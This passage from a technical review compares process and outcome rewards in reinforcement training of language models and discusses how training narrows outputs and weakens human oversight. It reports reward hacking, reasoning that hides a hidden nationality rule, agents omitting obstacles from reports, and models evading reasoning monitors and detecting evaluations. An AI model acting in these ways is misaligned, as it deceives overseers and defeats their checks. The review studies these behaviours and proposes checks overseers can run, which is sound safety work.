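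Setlur and colleagues did train the solver, adding progress rewards to the outcome reward. They write that step scorers trained on automatic labels had previously improved on outcome scorers by only 1% to 2%. With progress rewards, Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters ended more than 7% more accurate than with outcome reward alone, and the smaller one learned about six times as fast. The weakest prover they tried, a 2-billion-parameter model, worked best for training both models, even though they overtook it within a few updates.

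Three months later, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) listed process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts and gave three reasons:

- It is hard to define a step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, and human labelling doesn't scale.
- A learned scorer "inevitably leads to reward hacking", meaning that the policy learns to earn high scores without solving the problem. Retraining the scorer takes more computing power and complicates the whole system.

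DeepSeek still found step scorers good at ranking finished responses and guiding search, and said its failures did not prove the approach couldn't work. But its results weakened the case that step rewards were necessary. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% in training that rewarded only correct answers and proper formatting.

### Coverage, entropy and calibration

Few comparisons of outcome and process rewards measure anything besides accuracy. The best evidence on coverage still comes from Setlur and colleagues, who sampled the 2-billion-parameter model up to 128 times per problem. Its pass@k was more than 7% higher with progress rewards than with outcome reward alone at every number of attempts. With 64 or more attempts, the model trained on outcomes alone did worse than the model before reinforcement, the same crossover seen in Yue and colleagues' curves.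 Setlur and colleagues suggest low entropy as the cause but don't isolate its effect.

The earlier model had failed to solve some problems in 256 attempts. With 16 or 32 attempts, the policy trained on progress solved substantially more of these problems than the policy trained on outcomes. Part of this gain came from search, which also used the progress scores to choose which partial solutions to continue.

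*Rewarding the Scientific Process* (Qiu, Du and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest recent comparison, using data-analysis tasks. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model was trained with GRPO, once with outcome reward alone and once with a reward that weighted the outcome and the average step score equally. After 200 updates with outcome reward alone, entropy had fallen to about 0.12 and the reward had stopped rising. With step scores, entropy stayed around 0.18 and the reward kept rising. Step scores also raised accuracy on two data-analysis benchmarks, to 78.7% and 64.8%, and improved pass@3.

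This is evidence that step scores can slow entropy collapse, but three attempts are too few to measure coverage well, and Qiu and colleagues didn't count distinct approaches. The extra entropy could also have come partly from errors in the scores. Park and colleagues found that random rewards raise entropy when updates aren't clipped at the upper bound, and Qiu and colleagues used Clip-Higher, which loosens that bound.

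*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) found that process rewards preserved variety on a path-finding task. The models that kept their variety used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each next move, while the less varied models used policy gradients, the family that includes GRPO. With only outcome rewards, Q-learning's accuracy fell to nearly zero. The result favours combining Q-learning with process rewards, so it can't be applied directly to GRPO with step scores.

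Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained a half-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K with GRPO and varied only the reward. The process reward was the share of steps that matched a calculation in the reference solution, minus a penalty for very long solutions. They also checked the reasoning in 45 responses per model.

| Reward | Accuracy | Logically valid reasoning | Extra steps compared with the reference |
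| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outcome only | 53.8% | 40% | 3.6 |
| Process only | 63.7% | 22% | 6.5 |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.1% | 60% | 3.5 |
| 10% process, 90% outcome | 49.3% | Not reported | Not reported |

Process reward alone gave the best accuracy but the worst reasoning. The reasoning measurements contradict the abstract, which says the process-only model produced more valid steps and came closer to the reference length. With only 45 responses, the gap between 22% and 40% could be chance. Mixing rewards didn't reliably help either, since a small amount of process reward gave lower accuracy than none. Palandye and colleagues did not measure variety or coverage.

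The closest thing to a comparison of calibration is an experiment in which Uesato and colleagues let their system decline to answer. When it skipped the 30% of questions where the step scorer was least confident, its error rate fell from 14.1% to 2.7%. The outcome scorer achieved about the same fivefold reduction, but the reduction was only threefold for the model that had learned from final answers without first imitating human solutions. These figures reflect the scorer's confidence, not the solver's. Step scores that ignore the solver's stated confidence don't encourage it to express doubt any more than an outcome reward does, so there is little reason to expect them to fix overconfidence by themselves.

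### Groups that are all wrong and groups that are all right

The best argument that step rewards prevent narrowing is that they can provide a training signal when every rollout in a group fails and outcome rewards provide none. Suppose all eight rollouts fail, but three set up the correct equation before making a mistake. A step scorer can reward those three, which makes the policy more likely to set up the equation and later solve the problem. The policy may then keep and improve an approach that updates from other problems would otherwise have made less likely.

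The benefit depends on a scorer that can recognize a good start on a problem the policy can't yet solve. Sampling alone often isn't enough. If each completion has a 5% chance of succeeding after a good step, 16 sampled completions will all fail 44% of the time, and the step will then get the same score as a useless one. A trained scorer can do better by applying what it has learned from easier problems, but it can also carry over mistakes from them.

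Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give another argument for step rewards in *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*. Their theoretical analysis finds that outcome reward favours simple shortcuts when the training problems allow them, and that process rewards rule these shortcuts out. This makes outputs less varied in a useful way, but it doesn't determine how the policy divides its probability among the valid approaches that remain.

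The objective itself doesn't protect those approaches. As Pan and colleagues write it, training with step rewards maximizes the expected sum of the scores,

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{K}R_k\right]$$

where $R_k$ is the reward for step *k*. Nothing in this sum rewards a second approach for being different from the first.

When every rollout succeeds, step scores can do harm by giving equally correct rollouts different rewards. For example, if Qiu and colleagues' reward scores a group of four correct rollouts with five steps each, two might go straight to the answer and get full marks for every step. The other two first try a wrong column name, which earns half a mark for that step, so their average step score is 0.9. The total rewards are 1.00 and 0.95, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation enlarges this gap into advantages of +1 and −1. The policy learns to avoid the exploratory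 start, although it also led to correct answers.

Qiu and colleagues chose half marks to avoid discouraging exploration. In this group the half marks make no difference, because giving no marks for the wrong column name would lower the reward to 0.90 and the advantages would still be +1 and −1. Half marks help only when other differences in reward make up more of the spread within the group.

A KL penalty doesn't remove the problem, because if the penalty is weak, even a small difference in reward can strongly favour one correct solution over another, as in RLHF.

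Progress rewards can also favour one of two approaches that work equally well for the policy. Suppose the policy always succeeds with both algebra and geometry, but the prover finishes 90% of algebraic solutions and only 60% of geometric ones. Setlur and colleagues' training rule credits each step for its own progress, so the first algebraic step earns 0.3 times the weight on progress more than the first geometric one. If the prover were better at geometry, the first geometric step would earn more. Progress rewards can therefore preserve a rare approach or help eliminate it, depending on what the prover is good at.

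Process rewards also don't stop entropy from falling. One of the three algorithms behind the entropy results in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* was PRIME, a method with implicit step rewards, and entropy fell steeply with all three. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) explains the idea behind implicit rewards. It trains a model so that

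$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

predicts whether response *y* has the right answer. The logarithm of a response's probability is a sum over its tokens, so the prediction splits into a score for each token, and adding these up gives a score for each step. The method needs no step labels, and adding Math-Shepherd's labels brought no further improvement. Because such scores come entirely from final answers, PRIME is a weaker test of process rewards than a run with human labels would be. It does rule out the claim that any step-level signal is enough to keep entropy up.

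### Unusual steps and exploitable scores

A step scorer can narrow a model most directly by marking valid but unusual steps as wrong, as Palandye and colleagues' reward does by design. Suppose a problem asks for the cost of three pens at $4 each and three notebooks at $6 each, and the reference solution calculates 12, 18 and 30. A model that instead adds 4 and 6 and then multiplies by 3 gets no credit for its first step. At most one of its two steps matches the reference, even though its method is shorter and its answer is right.

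Learned scorers make similar mistakes. Qiu and colleagues tested three existing scorers on steps that contained an error but came from analyses with a correct final answer. In one example, an agent looked up a column called "dataset" and learned from the error message that the column didn't exist. The scorers often rated such steps as fatal mistakes. They also missed errors that produced no error message, such as a map that lacked a required area even though the program reported success.

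On DABStep, a set of data-analysis tasks, these mistakes made selection worse as the number of samples grew. A 72-billion-parameter scorer for mathematics chose a correct response 31.3% of the time from eight samples and 29.1% from 16. The most common answer among 16 samples was correct 38.0% of the time. Qiu and colleagues' own scorer, which can run code to check a step, reached 40.9% with only 4 billion parameters. Giving half marks for correctable errors contributed about one point of that score.

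Scorers have trouble with errors in mathematics as well. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) tested a scorer trained on sampled completions. On ProcessBench, where the task is to find the first wrong step, its F1 score, which falls with both missed errors and false alarms, was 38.8 out of 100 on MATH problems and below 19 on two sets of olympiad problems. *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested how well scorers find incorrect sentences in answers to everyday questions. A sentence-level scorer had an F1 of 0.32 out of 1, an outcome scorer 0.26, and the paper's improved scorer 0.34.

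Training on an imperfect scorer tends to make its errors matter more, because the policy keeps moving towards whatever the scorer overrates. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) shows this with a scorer trained on 10,000 rollouts. The scores on validation tasks kept rising, while the agent's success rate peaked and then fell. One likely reason is that the policy had drifted away from the kind of rollouts the scorer was trained on. Checking outcomes catches this decline, which the scores alone don't show.

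The way a reward combines step scores creates loopholes. If it adds up the estimated chances of success, a model can get a higher reward by padding its solution with harmless steps. If it takes an average, padding hides mistakes. For example, one wrong step in four gives 0.75, but adding six trivial correct steps raises the average to 0.9. Progress rewards close this loophole, because a step that leaves the chance of success unchanged adds no reward. Setlur and colleagues saw an extreme version of padding when they rewarded the chance of success as estimated by a strong prover. The prover could solve the problem from almost any point, so the policy narrowed to only rephrasing the question.

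Ordinary tests of step scorers can miss all this. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026) points out that these tests usually measure whether a scorer finds errors or ranks right solutions above wrong ones, not how it behaves when solutions are optimized to raise its score. *VeriGate* (2026) also warns against using these scores as the main reward.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* aims to make scorers better at detecting subtle errors. A generator turns correct steps into subtly wrong ones, the scorer learns to detect them, and both improve together. When the scorer guided other models at test time, their accuracy was 3.4 points higher on average than with the best earlier scorer. But the training labels come from comparing each altered step with a reference solution, including its numbers and the order of its operations. This comparison could label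 a valid step as an error because it takes a different route, so the scorer might learn to catch more errors but also to reject more valid, unusual methods.

Programs can sometimes check steps without a learned scorer. In *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), each operation has specified kinds of input and output, and a program checks whether each step matches them. This check doesn't favor one valid step over another because of style, but it also can't distinguish promising steps from pointless ones. *LeanPRM* uses the proof checker Lean to label steps, then trains a model on those labels to score proofs written in ordinary language. The labels are more reliable than another model's judgments, but a policy could still exploit the learned scorer.

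### Cost and the simpler remedies

Scoring steps takes more labor or computation than the other ways of preserving variety. Uesato and colleagues discarded about a fifth of their human labels because annotators disagreed too often or the problem was ambiguous. Automatic scorers instead require computation for training and use. Qiu and colleagues' scorer uses about 21,500 tokens per sample to run code and inspect the results, although checking many samples in parallel reduces the average time to 3.3 seconds. Song and colleagues' exploration bonuses only require counting final answers, and stopping training earlier saves money.

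Another option needs no step labels, but the base model must still be available. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) uses the base model and selectively brings in the reinforcement-trained model's choices. With Qwen3-4B, the base model produced 15.6 distinct openings on average, the trained model 3.2 and the mixture 9.7, while the mixture's accuracy was 19.0%, close to the trained model's 19.8%. (An opening was the first 300 characters, so some of the differences may be only in wording.) In another comparison, pass@256 was 72.5% for the mixture, 66.8% for the trained model and 68.3% for the base model. According to the paper, the mixture's advantage over the trained model is well supported, but its advantage over the base model is not.

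Entropy controls also take little compute, but they don't reliably improve coverage. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, GRPO with one update per batch solved 74.4% of mathematics problems at least once in repeated attempts. Clip-Higher ended with more than four times as much entropy but solved 73.8%. A process reward that only raised entropy could also fail to improve coverage, so Setlur and colleagues' pass@k results are better evidence about coverage than Qiu and colleagues' entropy curves.

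None of these experiments compares step rewards with exploration bonuses, early stopping or model mixtures on the same model and computing budget. On present evidence, the simpler methods are the better first choice for a developer mainly concerned about lost coverage on problems with checkable answers. Step rewards are more useful where nearly every rollout fails, because bonuses for new answers can push the policy toward different answers but can't identify which parts of an attempt were worth keeping. A developer could also use step scores only for groups without a right answer, which would keep the signal from failed attempts without favoring some correct attempts over others.

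## What narrowing means for human oversight

People who supervise a language model can't redo all its work, so they look for signs of trouble, such as an expression of doubt, a different answer on a second try, a visible mistake in the reasoning, or a mention of a problem nobody asked about. Narrowing can weaken all of these signs. A model that makes fewer mistakes after training may therefore be harder to supervise, because its remaining mistakes are harder to notice.

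After RLVR, the model that Damani and colleagues tested on HotpotQA was right 63% of the time, but its stated confidence did not separate right answers from wrong ones. A reviewer with time to check only the 20 least confident of 100 answers would expect to find seven or eight of the 37 errors, about as many as in a random 20. Calibration rewards can correct much of this problem, at least on familiar kinds of questions.

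### Sixteen samples that agree on a wrong answer

An overseer who doesn't trust a model's stated confidence can ask it the same question many times and check the answers if they vary. This works as long as the model's wrong answers vary more than its right ones.

Suppose the right answer to a question is 42, but the model usually answers 36. Before training, the model gives 36 in 60% of samples, so an overseer who draws 16 samples would see about ten 36s and six other answers. The chance that all 16 are 36 is $0.6^{16}$, or 0.03%. After training, the model gives 36 in 99% of samples, and that chance rises to $0.99^{16}$, or 85%, so the overseer would most likely see all 16 samples agree on the wrong answer.

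Training need not have included this question, because updates on other problems can also make the model's answers to it more alike. If training did include it, GRPO would now rarely correct the mistake, since at least 92% of groups of eight rollouts would contain only wrong answers.

Agreement also becomes more common on questions that the model gets right, so its overall value depends on both kinds of question. With made-up figures for 100 questions and 16 samples each:

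| | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions where the most common answer is right | 60 | 70 |
| Share of samples giving that answer when it is right | 95% | 99.9% |
| Share of samples giving that answer when it is wrong | 60% | 99% |
| Questions where all 16 agree on the right answer | 26.4 | 68.9 |
| Questions where all 16 agree on a wrong answer | 0.01 | 25.5 |

Before training, the samples agree completely on about 26 of the 100 questions, and practically all of those answers are right. After training, they agree on about 94, and 27% of those answers are wrong, only slightly below the 30% error rate over all the questions. Disagreement is still a good sign of a mistake, but it now occurs on only four or five of the 30 wrong answers.

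Real models can be much less extreme than this. After GRPO, Song and colleagues' model still gave about twice as many distinct answers to unsolved problems as to solved ones, so agreement among its samples remained informative.

Drawing more samples is a slow way to find other answers. If the model gives the same wrong answer 99% of the time, an overseer needs 69 samples for an even chance of seeing a different one. The model from before reinforcement may be more useful as a second opinion. In the example, its 16 samples would almost certainly disagree about the question whose answer is 42. They would also disagree on more than half of the questions it usually gets right, so the overseer would have many more answers to check.

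### Whether the reasoning affects the answer

Sixteen solutions with different wording look like sixteen independent attempts. If the model settles on its answer before it starts to reason, they are closer to sixteen justifications of one decision. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, tested how often this happens. (They are not the team behind *Not All Entropy Is Equal*.)

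Their first measure, Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR), cuts the written reasoning short and makes the model answer at once. Let $p_k$ be the probability that the model then gives its original answer after only the first *k* tokens of reasoning, and $p_T$ the probability after all *T* tokens. The score is

$$\mathrm{CIR}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathrm{JS}(p_k,p_T)$$

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between two yes-or-no distributions, one with probability $p_k$ of "yes" and the other with $p_T$. It is zero when the probabilities are equal and, measured in bits, at most 1.

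If the model gives its answer a probability of 0.9 from the start, CIR is 0. If the probability jumps from 0.1 to 0.9 halfway through the reasoning, CIR is about 0.27. If it jumps after the first fifth and the model spends the rest checking its work, CIR is 0.11. A score close to zero means that the reasoning hardly affected the answer, as Yu and colleagues conclude. But a score around 0.1 could also come from a model that solved the problem early and then checked it.

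Their other measure, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), concerns whether a reader could get the answer from the reasoning. The researchers delete any explicit statement of the answer and ask another model, GPT-4o-mini, to follow what is left. It does this once with the original question and once without. SR is 1 if it reaches the same answer both times and 0 otherwise. (Taken literally, the formula would also give 1 if GPT-4o-mini found no answer either time. The low scores for vague reasoning suggest that the researchers did not count such cases as matches.)

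SR is lenient, because reasoning can skip steps or reach a wrong answer and still score 1. Allowing wrong answers suits an overseer, who can find a mistake more easily in clear reasoning than in vague reasoning. The choice of checking model made little difference, since scores from GPT-4.1-mini correlated almost perfectly with those from GPT-4o-mini.

### Better answers without better reasoning

Yu and colleagues used GRPO, with a reward for the final answer, to train Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and a Llama model with 3 billion. All were already instruction-tuned but had not been through RLVR. The 40 training tasks came from ReasoningGym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles such as rotating a matrix, sorting words or completing a small Sudoku. Each run used 20,000 examples of one task and allowed up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning.

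For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18. SR fell on 17. These results show that higher accuracy doesn't guarantee better reasoning, but they don't show that outcome reward generally makes reasoning worse, since each measure fell on fewer than half the tasks. Tasks that started with low scores rarely improved, and both measures rose reliably only where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points. Larger accuracy gains tended to come with larger gains in SR (a rank correlation of 0.57), but the correlation with gains in CIR was only 0.17 and could be due to chance.

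The strongest evidence comes from a control in which the researchers trained the same model to answer immediately, without reasoning. On tasks where CIR and SR had both ended below 0.15, this model was about five points more accurate on average than the one trained to reason. On the other tasks, the model trained to reason was 18 points ahead. This suggests that the model could learn what it needed for the first group of tasks without written reasoning. In one extreme case, the Llama model's whole reasoning for futoshiki, a number-placement puzzle, had become "reasoning process here", a placeholder from its instructions.

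On the hardest level of MATH problems, by contrast, RLVR raised accuracy from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. Useless reasoning is therefore mainly a risk on tasks that a model can learn to do without written reasoning. An overseer can't assume that reasoning that was informative in mathematics will be equally informative on other tasks.

### Two remedies

One remedy is to show the model some good reasoning before RLVR. Yu and colleagues chose eight tasks where both scores had ended near zero and had OpenAI's o3-mini write step-by-step solutions, as if teaching a student. The model learned to imitate the reasoning but not the final answers, and then went through RLVR. The approximate averages at the end were:

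| Solutions imitated first | CIR | SR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy also improved, from about 30% without imitation to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets. Without imitation, accuracy had risen early in training while CIR and SR both fell. But imitation may make solutions less varied, as Karouzos and colleagues found for Olmo 3, although Olmo's imitation stage used far more than 512 examples.

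The alternative needs no worked solutions. It adds SR or CIR to the reward for each rollout:

$$r = r_{\mathrm{outcome}} + \alpha\,\mathrm{SR} \qquad\text{or}\qquad r = r_{\mathrm{outcome}} + \beta\,\mathrm{CIR}$$

To save computation, the researchers estimated CIR from ten points in the reasoning instead of at every token. A weight of 1 worked best for either measure. Rewarding one measure generally also raised the other, and final accuracy stayed about the same as with outcome reward alone. Three more runs with the CIR reward also ended near that accuracy, though they improved more slowly at first. On tasks that the starting model almost never solved, the added rewards did not reliably help it solve more.

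Both rewards have loopholes. A model can raise SR by copying the question into its reasoning, since the checker then has the question either way. Yu and colleagues tested for this by deleting paraphrases of the question before checking, and SR still improved. They don't discuss a loophole in CIR. If the answer's probability jumps from 0.1 to 0.9 after nine tenths of the reasoning, the score is 0.48, compared with 0.27 when the jump comes halfway. A model could therefore raise its reward by delaying the decisive step. Such delays are unlikely to explain the whole gain, because the rewarded reasoning also contained concrete steps and explicit calculations more often. Its wording narrowed slightly, with less variety than after imitation.

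Rewarding reasoning steps lets people specify which reasoning is acceptable, but pressure on how that reasoning looks can make it less informative.

### Reasoning that leaves out the real reason

Reasoning can affect the answer, lead a reader to the same conclusion and still be misleading. *Do models say what they learn?*, a write-up of preliminary research, describes a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters that learned to judge loan applications. The reward depended mainly on whether its decision matched a hidden rule, which was to approve every Canadian and reject every American. (It also included small rewards for format.)

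The model learned the rule within about 150 updates and followed it in 99.5% of 2,000 new applications. It mentioned nationality in 43.9% of responses, compared with 42.8% before training, mostly when summarizing the application and never as a factor in its reasoning. When two applicants differed only in nationality, the model treated the same $1,090 gap between income and expenses as a minor concern for the Canadian and a high risk for the American.

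The researchers then took 1,200 responses whose reasoning did not mention nationality, changed the nationality in the prompt and left the reasoning unchanged. About 85% of the decisions stayed the same. This suggests that the decisions mostly followed from the written reasoning, and that nationality had influenced which arguments the model wrote down. CIR and SR could both be high for such reasoning, because neither measures why the model chose one argument over another.

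The experiment used one chat model, which earlier training may have made reluctant to cite nationality. The researchers also tried rules based on attributes that a lender might openly consider, such as education or occupation. In most cases the model still cited the deciding attribute fairly rarely. It tended to cite the attribute more after training if citing it had correlated with correct decisions beforehand, and less if citing it had correlated with wrong ones. This is the expected effect of a reward that reinforces whatever appears in successful rollouts. Such a reward can't reinforce giving the true reason if the model never gives it to begin with.

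### Obstacles that go unmentioned

Overseers of AI agents often read a report of the work instead of the work itself, so they depend on the agent to mention what went wrong. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that, in two tests, the two new models failed more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. On most other alignment tests they scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra, and they took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. OpenAI added instructions to its coding agent, Codex, that substantially reduce the omissions.

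Omissions like these make a clean report less reassuring. Suppose an agent meets a serious obstacle in 10% of its jobs. If it reports 95% of them, then when a report mentions no obstacle, there is a 0.6% chance that the job had one. If it reports only 60%, the chance is 4.3%, over seven times as high, even though the agent meets obstacles just as often.

OpenAI's results don't show that outcome reward caused the change, because the old and new models may differ in many other ways. An outcome reward could contribute, especially if the checker fails any work that the agent describes as incomplete, since the agent then loses reward for mentioning a missing file. Training a model to imitate reports that leave out such details, or to write shorter reports, could have the same effect.

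OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section headed "Blocker Deception", but an agent can also fail to mention an obstacle because it lost track of the problem during a long job. Either way, the overseer doesn't learn about the obstacle. The success of the Codex instructions suggests that the models can often report obstacles when asked, much as the models in Shin's radiology scenarios reported dangerous findings when the request was open-ended.

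*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays the same system card's finding that, in some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its written reasoning. Mowshowitz expects such monitoring to lose much of its value, but thinks that for now monitors could still catch particular attempts at sabotage if they have access to the model's actions as well as its reasoning. Again, the comparison does not isolate the reward as the cause.

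### Predictable models are easier to test

Narrowing can also help an overseer. Suppose a model responds to a request in a harmful way once in a thousand times. A tester who draws 100 samples has only about a 10% chance of seeing the harmful response, but a million users making the same request will see it about a thousand times. If training narrows the model to a single response, one sample is enough to find out whether that response is harmful. Engineers can also reproduce a consistent fault, and check that they have fixed it, far more easily than an intermittent one. And if training has mostly removed different ways of being wrong, there are fewer faults to find.

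The advantage applies to one prompt at a time. A model that always answers one wording of a question the same way may answer another wording differently and just as reliably, so testers should use the samples they save to try more varied prompts. Shared mistakes are also more damaging. If one model in 16 gives a different answer, someone may investigate, but if every copy makes the same mistake, all its users are affected and none of them sees a discrepancy.

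Tests are also less useful if a model behaves differently when it detects them. According to OpenAI's summary, quoted by Mowshowitz, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting evaluations than its predecessor did. A model's behavior can be consistent within tests and within real use but still differ between the two.

Narrowing makes a model more predictable by concentrating it on fewer responses. It can also make the model uniformly confident or lead it to neglect relevant context, but these effects don't make the model easier to test, so an overseer has no reason to accept them for the sake of predictability.

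### Checks an overseer can run

Developers can do the most to detect narrowing because they have the model from before reinforcement. They can give both versions the same problems and sampling settings, then compare coverage and calibration. They should list the problems that only one version solves, as well as the averages, and the scoring program should accept correct answers in any format. Calibration tests should include unfamiliar kinds of problems and report AUROC as well as ECE. Running the comparison at several points during training would show whether coverage is still falling after accuracy has levelled off, which would be a reason to stop training.

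Someone who has only the finished model can still test how reliable agreement among its samples is, using questions with known answers that are similar to those the model will face in use. If all 16 samples agree on 59 of the questions and all 59 answers are right, the error rate among unanimous answers is probably below 5%. (At an error rate of 5%, 59 right answers in a row would occur less than 5% of the time.) A few errors among the 59 would be a reason to keep checking answers even when the samples agree.

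An overseer can test whether a model's reasoning affects its answer by cutting the reasoning off at several points and asking for the answer immediately. If the answer hardly ever changes, the reasoning is a poor guide to how the model reached it. The overseer can also change one fact that should be irrelevant, such as an applicant's nationality, and check whether the answer changes. This can reveal hidden reasons that the first test would miss. It works even when the overseer can't see any reasoning, but only for facts that someone thought to change.

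An overseer can easily test whether a model reports obstacles by removing a necessary file from some practice jobs and counting how many reports mention that it is missing. The count gives a rough estimate of how much to trust a report that mentions no problems.

Finally, an overseer can ask an open question as well as a narrow one. For example, after asking an agent to repair a failing test, the overseer could ask in a separate request what the agent was unable to do and what else in the files the project's maintainers should know about. A separate request is better than a line at the end of the original one because a fresh copy of the model can read the files without being in the middle of the repair. Shin's critic worked this way and caught every omitted danger, but it also raised three false alerts in 24 harmless scenarios. At those rates, if one case in a hundred contained a serious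 problem, 1,000 cases would produce about 10 true alerts and 124 false ones. Reading 134 alerts to find 10 dangers is worthwhile for chest scans, but it may not be for routine changes to a website.
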